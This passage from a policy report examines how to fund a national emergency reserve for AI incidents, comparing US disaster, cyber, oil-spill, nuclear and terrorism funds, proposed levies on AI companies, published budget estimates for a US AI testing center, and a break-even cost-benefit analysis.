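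Congress therefore had to approve extra money for each epidemic. For Zika this took about seven months, from the White House's request in February 2016 to a law in September. Officials told GAO that while they waited they had to search for money and eventually took some from another programme (*Public Health Preparedness*, 2023).

### Small funds for the first days

Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund in 2018, after these three epidemics. The fund has received $25 million in each of the last three years and keeps whatever the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) doesn't spend. The health secretary can release money by declaring a public health emergency, or by finding that an outbreak may be imminent and could threaten national security or public health. The second route is the more useful model for AI because it lets officials spend money when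 they only suspect an emergency.

By May 2023 the CDC had used $211 million from the fund on Covid-19, Ebola and mpox, including for testing and airport screening. Officials told GAO that ready, flexible and regularly replenished money had helped them respond faster. They have an interest in saying so, but they had also experienced having to search for money to respond to Zika. But Congress had put only $135 million into the fund before Covid-19, and added $600 million after the pandemic began. In March 2026 the balance was $541.3 million.

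Its main limitation is that it covers only infectious diseases. An older Public Health Emergency Fund, from 1983, covers every kind of health emergency, but its broad legal purpose hasn't kept it funded. Nobody has used it or added money to it for more than 25 years. It contains $56,508, less than it would cost to hire forty engineers for a day at the rate assumed earlier for the EU's reserve.

The closest US model for an AI emergency is CISA's Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The infrastructure law of 2021 gave it about $20 million a year for five years, ending in fiscal year 2026. The U.S. Code's section on the *Cyber Response and Recovery Fund* lets CISA spend the money on finding intruders, analysing malicious software and repairing networks. CISA can also give grants to public and private organisations for replacement equipment and contract technicians. In the invented emergency at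 the sign-in supplier, the fund could have paid for much of what the small hospitals lacked.

To release the money, the homeland security secretary has to declare a "significant incident" after consulting the National Cyber Director. The U.S. Code requires the secretary to find that a specific incident has happened or is about to happen, and that other available resources are probably insufficient. The secretary can't delegate the decision.

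No secretary appears to have made such a declaration. At the end of fiscal year 2025 the fund held $80 million, all of its first four instalments. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), a record of the budget office's decisions, shows the 2023 instalment carried forward intact, and OpenOMB has the same entry for 2024. The fund was therefore not used during the attack on Change Healthcare or the CrowdStrike outage. In April the White House forecast that CISA would commit $20 million during 2026, but this does not show that a secretary has made a declaration.

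There may have been good reasons for this, since CrowdStrike's customers mostly repaired their own machines and Change's customers needed income more than technicians. But nobody knows how long a declaration would take or how soon a hospital would receive anything. In November 2022 the budget office also made CISA wait until five business days after the department submitted a final plan for using the fund, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022). The 2025 record no longer contains this condition.

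The trigger's wording could also cause difficulty. The U.S. Code takes its definition of an incident from general cybersecurity law. That definition covers an agent that breaks into a supplier, but it might not cover a grid company's own agent that switches reactors badly within the permissions its operator gave it. In the invented grid emergency, officials would have needed the money in the first six hours, when they could not tell a faulty update from a hijacking.

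A reserve could require higher authorization for larger sums. The duty officer might commit up to $1 million on suspicion alone, enough to pay about forty engineers for two weeks. A named senior official could approve up to $10 million, and only larger sums would need a minister's declaration. These amounts are illustrative. The officer would have to report each payment to the legislature within days, and auditors could recover money from anyone who had misused it. An occasional false alarm would waste some money, but much less than a delayed response could cost.

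### The oil industry's levy

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund shows how an industry can pay for its own emergencies. The levy behind it began in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. In recent years companies paid 9 cents on each barrel of domestic crude oil and imported petroleum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The Coast Guard administers the fund, which also collects fines, interest and costs recovered from polluters.

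The government can spend up to $150 million a year from the fund on oil spills without a new vote in Congress. It pays for cleanup and eligible claims, then bills whoever was responsible. Polluters can also do the cleanup themselves under a federal coordinator. Spending on any single spill is limited to $1.5 billion so that one disaster can't empty the fund.

Paying first and billing later would suit AI emergencies well. In the hypothetical emergency, the supplier did not find the developer until 07:00, and a fund that worked this way would not have had to wait until then.

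The fund has ample money, but the levy that finances it has lapsed repeatedly. The fund's balance reached $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, and interest alone has recently exceeded spending. Congress let the levy lapse from 1995 until 2006, when the balance fell to $485 million, and again throughout 2019. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirms that the levy expired again on 31 December 2025, and no law appears to have restored it. *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax* (Borst, 2026) reports that Republicans in both chambers introduced bills to abolish a related levy on oil, which pays for cleaning up toxic sites.

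A pause is defensible with $9.6 billion in reserve, but an AI levy would be more reliable if it automatically stopped at a target balance and restarted when the balance fell below it.

The fund has also never had to pay for the worst case. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP and its partners paid about $67 billion themselves. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt long before paying that much, and the fund's limit would have covered only a small fraction of the bill.

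### Shared liability and government backstops

The US nuclear industry covers this kind of loss under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires the operator of each nuclear site to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, every reactor operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available in total. Operators pay this second layer only after an accident. For the most serious accidents, they also give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

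After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly began paying the living costs of families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The second layer has never been needed, so it is untested.

Five AI developers could create a $1 billion pool by promising $200 million each. The pool would require no cash in advance, and each company would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But the pool would work only if the companies could pay when the money was due, and a serious AI disaster might cut off investment in all five at once. Some AI developers rely heavily on new investment, unlike nuclear operators, which have power stations and steady customers. Those developers would need to put part of the money aside or get a bank to guarantee it.

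The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, has the government share losses with insurers. The Treasury must first certify an act of terrorism, and total insured losses must exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year. The government pays 80% of losses above that, up to a limit of $100 billion for all losses in a year. It can recover some of its costs through later surcharges on policyholders.

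The law helped keep terrorism insurance on sale, but the Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under it, even after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The law would almost certainly not cover harm caused by an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions, because terrorism requires a person who wants to coerce the public or the government.

A similar backstop for AI would matter more if private insurers withdrew. Since January 2026, standard US business policies have come with optional exclusions for generative AI, and several large insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to limit their cover. No federal bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to create a liability pool or a backstop for AI losses.

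### Payout by formula

A formula can release emergency money without an official having to declare an emergency. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds that paid investors high interest. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. The conditions included numbers of deaths, spread between countries, a rising number of cases and a wait of at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak.

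Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing because the disease had not killed enough people in a second country. The bonds paid about $196 million for Covid-19 once analysts confirmed in April 2020 that the outbreak had met the conditions, more than three months after the first reports from Wuhan. Critics argued that the money came too late to help contain the virus, and the World Bank dropped its plan to issue more bonds.

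The designers had chosen strict conditions partly to make the bonds attractive to investors. A government using its own money could choose conditions that are met sooner. Suppose a reserve released $1 million automatically once ten hospitals had been without patient records for four hours. In the invented emergency, twenty hospitals had lost theirs by 03:00, so the money would have been available by 07:00. But conditions written today could easily miss the next emergency. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications would not have met any condition about hospitals. Automatic release should therefore only supplement the duty officer's judgement.

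### Improvised loans

Governments without a fund for victims have had to improvise. The cyberattack on Change Healthcare became known on 21 February 2024. On 9 March, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, began to offer hospitals and doctors advances on their future claims. By the time the scheme closed in July, Medicare had advanced more than $3 billion and recovered nearly all of it. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, lent about $9 billion more without interest.

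Loans suited this emergency because insurers still owed the hospitals for their work and would pay once the claims went through. The main flaw was the 17-day wait, which a large hospital can manage but which may leave a small practice unable to pay its staff. Officials might avoid most of the delay by setting the terms in advance, including who qualifies, how much they can borrow and how they repay.

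Britain took longer to help the suppliers of Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped making cars after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Four weeks later the government agreed to guarantee a bank loan of up to £1.5 billion. The company was the borrower, so the guarantee gave no money directly to its suppliers, many of them small firms with no other large customer. In early October the company started paying some suppliers in advance.

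A guarantee costs taxpayers nothing unless the borrower fails to repay. It works best for a large company with a good chance of recovery. The sixty hospitals in the invented emergency would do better with standard loans that each could request in an afternoon.

| Model | Source of money | What releases it | Record | Possible use in an AI reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Disaster Relief Fund | Yearly budget and supplements | Presidential declaration | Large sums, but FEMA paused long-term work in 2023 and 2024 | Later recovery, if the law covers AI |
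| Infectious disease fund | Yearly budget, with unspent money carried over | Health secretary's decision, even before an outbreak | $211 million used by May 2023 | First days |
| CISA's fund | About $20 million a year until 2026 | Homeland security secretary's declaration | Nothing spent by the end of fiscal year 2025 | First days, with an easier trigger |
| Oil spill fund | Levy on each barrel, fines, interest, recovered costs | A spill; $150 million a year without a new vote | $9.6 billion in 2024; levy lapsed three times | First days, with the bill sent to the developer |
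| Nuclear liability | Private insurance, then payments from every operator | Victims' claims | Insurers paid in 1979; shared layer never used | Compensation |
| Terrorism backstop | Insurers, then the government | Treasury certification | Never used | Very large losses |
| Pandemic bonds | Investors | A formula | Nothing for Ebola in Congo; about $196 million for Covid-19 | A small automatic payment |
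| Improvised loans | Government or the affected company | A decision during the crisis | 17 days for US hospitals; four weeks for the British guarantee | Loans with terms agreed beforehand |

### Proposals for AI companies to pay

The most direct proposal comes from *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*, a June 2024 opinion article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. It suggests that Congress make AI companies contribute to an emergency fund according to their revenue or the scale of their operations. An independent body would collect the money and pay claims. The article doesn't specify a rate or a trigger. The same fund would pay for rapid response, research into prevention and help for people harmed by AI. A few years of research grants would probably leave too little for rapid response.

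Politicians have since proposed much larger charges, mainly because they expect AI to eliminate jobs. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in every company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. A new national investment fund would hold the shares and pay Americans a 5% annual dividend, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The bill's text (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) cites Texas's and Alaska's long-established public funds as precedents.

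Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that AI companies would pay into, but he has not said how much they would contribute or whether the contribution would be a tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* also mentions tax scholar Jeremy Bearer-Friend's suggestion that companies pay in shares. Shares may suit a fund that pays dividends for decades, but they would be a bad choice for an emergency fund because their price would probably fall on the day of an AI disaster.

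Some executives support taxes on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for taxing AI companies to fund a basic income if AI causes lasting unemployment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). He has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would accept a 10% tax on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies often charge for, according to Fortune (2026).

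In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) want Congress to spend a one-time $500 million on matching credits for finding and repairing software flaws with AI. This would prevent some emergencies, but none of the money would go to responding to the others.

An emergency levy could be far smaller than any of these taxes. A 0.1% charge on annual revenue of $135 billion, roughly what press reports in 2026 imply for OpenAI and Anthropic together, would raise $135 million a year. AI laboratories' current revenue figures are unaudited, and an annual rate projected from a good month can be well above what a company earns in the year. A levy should therefore use audited accounts for a completed year, even though it would then lag behind the industry's fast growth.

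The oil levy is a rough precedent for this rate. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, it raised about $500 million a year, or 0.1% of the US oil industry's revenue. The article argues for keeping the levy, but its percentage is plausible, since the levy of 9 cents a barrel is 0.13% of a $70 price.

The levy would raise $135 million a year, almost seven times the yearly payment into CISA's fund. That could plausibly support a first-response fund but not compensation, because UnitedHealth's own costs from the Change Healthcare attack equal 23 years of the levy. Amodei's 3% would raise about $4 billion on the same revenue, though he wants that money for people who lose their jobs. Running costs should stay in the ordinary budget, so that the salaries of officials who may have to order a developer to stop its agent don't depend on that developer's sales.

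### Objections to a levy

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the cost. A developer might feel that its levy has already paid for its accidents. The oil fund limits this problem by billing the polluter, but a polluter whose costs exceed its legal liability limit can claim the excess back from the fund. A law for AI could remove that limit for a developer that had ignored its own alarms, and charge a higher levy rate for several years after an incident.

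Potential victims may also become careless if they expect help. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was attacked, and other companies may have noticed that the government helped anyway. Refusing all help would be a poor remedy, because the suppliers and patients who suffer usually had no say in the organisation's security. Help from engineers should be free, since a hospital worried about the bill may call too late. Compensation could be partial, and lower for organisations that had skipped basic precautions such as a second login check.

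Small developers would owe little at a 0.1% rate. A company with $5 million in revenue would owe $5,000, and might spend another $5,000 working out what it owed. It would be simpler to exempt every company's first $200 million in revenue, the threshold in the Sanders plan, and this would cost the fund little. The exemption should apply only to the levy, because a small company's agent can break into a hospital supplier as easily as a large company's, and the fund would have to pay for the response either way.

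Open-weight models are a harder problem because people can run them without paying the developer, so there may be no revenue to charge. The oil fund has a similar gap. It pays to clean up oil of any kind, but in 2011 the tax authority decided that crude oil from oil sands was exempt from the levy. This gap hasn't hurt the oil fund much, because it can usually recover its costs from whoever spilled the oil. An AI fund might not be able to do the same with an open-weight model, since the person responsible may be an anonymous criminal abroad.

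The gap could grow as open models become better at hacking. Some users of open models would pay a charge on computing power, but so would weather forecasters and drug researchers. According to PYMNTS, one critic warns that such a tax would slow other uses of computing and, if heavy, could push AI development out of the US. It seems better to accept that taxpayers and paying customers of the large developers will cover some emergencies they did not cause.

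A levy on sales within the country would apply to foreign developers too, just as the oil levy applied to imported petroleum, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its laboratory abroad. Collecting it from a foreign company with no local office would be difficult, and the company's government might retaliate, as the US has threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. With a levy of 0.1%, the dispute would probably cost more than the revenue was worth, so a government might start with the companies it can easily collect from.

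People would also argue about whether AI caused some losses. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread around the world from Ukraine and disabled thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers refused to pay most of a claim of about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was an act of war by Russia. A US appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A similar dispute about an AI agent could be harder to resolve, since the logs may be incomplete and several models may have been involved.

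Unlike Merck, a small hospital could not afford to wait, which is another reason to release emergency money and loans based on harm alone. The fund could then take over the hospital's right to sue the developer and spend the following years on the dispute.

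## What a reserve would cost and when it would pay

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for a complete reserve, so it is unclear whether a 0.1% levy would raise enough. The available estimates are for a larger CAISI, which would mostly test models and warn officials about them. These estimates are a useful start because a reserve would need that work too.

### What the published estimates include

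The center, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That implies the UK institute gets roughly $80 million. IFP puts the center's fiscal 2026 budget nearer $15 million because it also counts part of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. For 2027, the White House requested $27 million, including $16 million to test new models faster, evaluate Chinese ones and assess AI progress.

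IFP priced two versions of the center by listing the tasks in the AI Action Plan and estimating the staff needed for each. It assumed that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, which covers a salary of $195,200 plus overheads. The four groups of tasks cost $52 million, almost half of it for developing tests and standards. Support staff, other overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million. A limited version for $26 million could run basic tests, but it couldn't add AI-specific incident response to industry standards. The larger version could do that and help set up a network that alerts infrastructure companies to AI-enabled attacks, but neither version includes staff to repair computers at places such as hospitals.

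IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on its institute. This comparison isn't very informative, since testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

CAISI+, proposed in a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up, and would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. The annual cost is close to $1 million per technical employee, nearly three times IFP's figure, presumably because of the highly secure computing facility. Emergency response is one of the three core functions of CAISI+, but the memo divides the staff among research, policy, support, and security work such as probing models, and none of these groups would go to a victim's site.

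| Budget or estimate | Yearly cost | Mainly pays for | Missing from a full reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, actual | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Testing and standards | Almost everything else |
| UK AI Security Institute, actual | About $80 million (implied) | Testing and research | Response staff, victim support |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards | The same, plus most work with industry |
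| IFP, full version | Up to $84 million | More tests, monitoring, alerts to industry | Duty desk, engineers, emergency money |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus set-up | Tests, secure computing, warnings to the President | Engineers for victims, emergency money |

Some of the missing parts would be fairly cheap. At IFP's rate, the 30 positions needed to keep five specialists on duty around the clock would cost $10.5 million a year. Training 500 reservists for ten days at $1,500 a day would cost $7.5 million, and payments into a first-response fund like CISA's would add $20 million. Adding these to the highest CAISI+ estimate, with its set-up cost spread over ten years, brings the total to about $220 million a year. Spare machines and retainers for private engineers would increase it further.

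Preparing the possible victims could cost more than the standing body. The US has about 6,000 hospitals. If each spent $50,000 a year on offline copies and fallback drills, the total would be $300 million a year. None of these figures includes compensation.

CAISI would probably struggle to spend ten times its present budget well, because it has lost staff and has no permanent director.

### The break-even rule

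A cost-benefit analysis normally starts with the probability of the disaster, but nobody knows that probability for AI. Analysts can instead start from the cost and work out how likely or how damaging the disaster would have to be to justify the spending. US officials have long used this method, called break-even analysis, for counter-terrorism rules because they can't predict how often terrorists will attack.

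RAND has applied the method to AI in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to the summary on Society Speaks' discussion page *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), the study tests whether such an investment could be worthwhile under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In an October 2025 report, RAND uses similar reasoning to examine what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to each justify their cost.

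For a reserve, the rule needs four quantities. C is its yearly cost, p is the chance of a national-scale AI incident in a year, L is the loss from that incident, and r is the share of the loss that the reserve would avoid. The reserve pays for itself if

p × L × r > C

Suppose a reserve costs $155 million a year (C), and each year there is a 5% chance (p) of an emergency that would cause $50 billion in losses (L). The expected loss is then $2.5 billion a year, and the reserve has to avoid more than 6.2% of it to justify its cost. If the $50 billion built up evenly over a ten-day outage, the reserve would have to end the outage about 15 hours sooner.

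All three inputs are illustrative. The $155 million comes from a published estimate, but it is the cost of something other than a full reserve. The table shows how much the answer depends on these inputs.

| Case | C | p | L | Share of the loss the reserve must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $155 million | 5% | $50 billion | 6.2% |
| Cheapest CAISI+ | $67 million | 5% | $50 billion | 2.7% |
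| Twice the cost | $310 million | 5% | $50 billion | 12.4% |
| Rarer incidents | $155 million | 1% | $50 billion | 31% |
| More frequent incidents | $155 million | 10% | $50 billion | 3.1% |
| Smaller loss | $155 million | 5% | $10 billion | 31% |
| Larger loss | $155 million | 5% | $200 billion | 1.6% |
| Rarer and smaller | $155 million | 1% | $10 billion | 155%, which is impossible |

Plausible costs differ by a factor of about five, while plausible values of p and L differ by much more. Finding out what the body would accomplish is therefore more useful than arguing over whether it needs 80 specialists or 150.

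The rule also leaves out small incidents. Jackson argues that AI accidents much smaller than a national catastrophe could be so frequent that their total cost is very large. If a duty desk saved $1 million in each of 30 small incidents a year, the reserve would need to avoid 5% of the large loss instead of 6.2%.

### Evidence on the size of the loss

L has the most evidence of the three unknowns. The CrowdStrike outage, the most expensive of those discussed earlier, cost large US companies an estimated $5–10 billion, so $50 billion is at least five times as much. An AI incident on CrowdStrike's scale would be closer to the table's $10 billion row, where the reserve would have to avoid 31% of the loss. That seems doubtful if the supplier withdraws the fault as quickly as CrowdStrike did.

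Insurers' models produce much larger losses. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, that a cyberattack on the US East Coast power grid could cost the economy $1 trillion. That figure is for the most extreme version of the scenario, and the loss in the standard version was $243 billion. In another Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

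These models were built to estimate what insurers might have to pay, which is only part of the loss. In the $1 trillion case, insurers would pay $71 billion, or about 7%. A reserve's planners should use the full economic loss, since uninsured hospitals and households would bear most of it.

There have also been few real disasters to check the models against. In a panel report from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a professional body for insurance risk analysts, experts wanted new models for catastrophic cyber risk and noted that "catastrophe" has no universal definition. Insurers' scenarios are therefore good evidence that a loss above $50 billion is possible, but weak evidence that $50 billion is typical.

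### Almost no evidence on probability or effectiveness

There has been no national-scale AI incident from which to estimate p, but this does not establish that p is low. If the yearly chance were 60%, a country would still have about a 6% chance of getting through three years without an incident. Those years also provide little evidence about the risk from agents that are much better at hacking than their predecessors.

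Expert surveys are the main alternative. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, most risks reached a 10% chance over five years, or about 2% a year for a single risk. Using that rate in the worked example would raise the required r to about 15%. But the experts weren't estimating the chance of a national-scale incident as defined here, and their answers, however informed, are opinions.

The evidence on r may be even thinner. Nobody has used an AI reserve, and the actuaries' panel saw a need for more data even on how well controls that thousands of companies already use, such as multi-factor authentication, reduce cyber risk.

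The value of r also depends on when the damage happens. A reserve could prevent little of the loss from a blackout that lasts 16 hours, because most of its engineers would still be travelling. It could do more in a slower emergency like the one at Change Healthcare.

A standing body could start to measure r in its first years by recording when help arrived and how quickly each victim recovered. If it had too few engineers for several equally urgent hospitals, it could draw lots to decide who gets them first. Comparing the hospitals' recovery times would then show how much the engineers helped, because chance alone would have decided the order. Livesay (2025), in *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*, reports that RAND considers collecting incident data important for a federal cyber insurance backstop, and a reserve could contribute to the same records.

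### What rare, enormous losses do to the average

L is an average, and when losses are heavy-tailed, a few vastly larger disasters can account for most of it. Suppose a national-scale incident costs $5 billion in 90% of cases, $50 billion in 9% and $2 trillion in 1%. The average is $29 billion, and $20 billion of that comes from the rarest case.

A country could have 20 such incidents and still have an 82% chance of never experiencing the largest kind. The average loss in its records would then be about $9 billion. With p at 5%, officials relying on those records would think a $155 million reserve had to avoid 34% of the loss to break even, when the true figure was 11%.

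The Pareto distribution is a common model of heavy tails. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss counted and α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. If α is greater than 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). With m at $5 billion, lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median loss only from about $8 billion to $9 billion, but raises the average from $15 billion to $55 billion. Twenty incidents would be too few to distinguish these two values of α reliably. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite average, although the size of the economy limits actual losses.

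Heavy tails seem to strengthen the case for a reserve only if it would help in the largest disasters. In the example with three sizes of loss, suppose the reserve avoids 20% of a $5 billion loss, 10% of a $50 billion loss and none of a $2 trillion loss. Calculating the saving for each size before averaging gives a benefit of $68 million a year, which is less than the reserve would cost. Multiplying the average share avoided, about 19%, by the average loss of $29 billion and the 5% annual chance of a loss would wrongly put the benefit at $274 million a year, well above the cost.

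The reserve could still pay for itself if it kept some incidents from growing. Preventing one in ten of the $2 trillion cases would be worth about $100 million a year, which would raise the total benefit to $168 million, just enough to cover the cost. In this example, the authority to contain an agent early is worth more than the engineering work of repairing the damage.

### Whether prevention would be a better use of the money

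Prevention reduces the chance of an incident instead of its cost. If it lowers p by a share q, the expected yearly loss with both prevention and response is

p(1 − q) × L(1 − r)

Cutting the chance of an incident by 6.2% is therefore worth as much as cutting the loss by 6.2%. Doing either also makes the other less valuable. If prevention halved p to 2.5%, the reserve in the worked example would have to avoid 12.4% of the loss to pay for itself.

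The case for prevention is particularly strong when nobody could repair the damage. The economist Charles Jones asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), his model suggests at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and over 20% in some scenarios. His reasoning starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death, typically around $10 million or more. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth at least $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head.

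Jones's lower figure is 2,000 times the $155 million in the example, but it can't justify the reserve. A model of extinction risk doesn't show that hospital engineers would reduce that risk. Spending the same money on research into how to control AI systems might reduce that risk more.

Research also has benefits that response spending lacks, so a favourable break-even result for research wouldn't carry over to a reserve. Suppose a $10 billion research programme produces results that remain useful for ten years, at a cost of $1 billion a year. If safety were its only benefit, it would have to avoid 40% of the expected loss to break even, using the same p and L as before. But more reliable AI might also be more useful to businesses, and an increase in US output of about 0.003% would cover the whole cost even if no disaster ever threatened. A duty roster has no comparable commercial benefit,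 and the country has to pay for it every year.

On the other hand, prevention depends heavily on developers, some of them abroad, and a government can't supervise every copy of an open-weight model. Response engineers can help whatever the cause, including an ordinary software fault. This meets one of the tests for preparatory measures in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, which is that such measures should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared AI risks prove unlikely. Private companies already spend money to prevent accidents in their own models, but almost nobody pays to keep responders ready to help outside organizations such as hospitals. The first few million dollars might therefore achieve more if spent on response than on prevention.

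The two kinds of spending also overlap. Most of the $155 million for CAISI+ would pay for testing, which can prevent incidents as well as prepare responders for them. CAISI+ would break even in the worked example if it reduced both the chance of an incident and the resulting loss by a little over 3%.

The rule is better applied to each part of a reserve than used to choose between prevention and response as a whole. With p at 5% and L at $50 billion, a $10.5 million duty desk would have to avoid 0.42% of the loss to justify its cost. That is equivalent to ending a ten-day outage one hour sooner, which a call to the right developer might achieve. If p were 0.5%, the desk would have to shorten the outage by ten hours.
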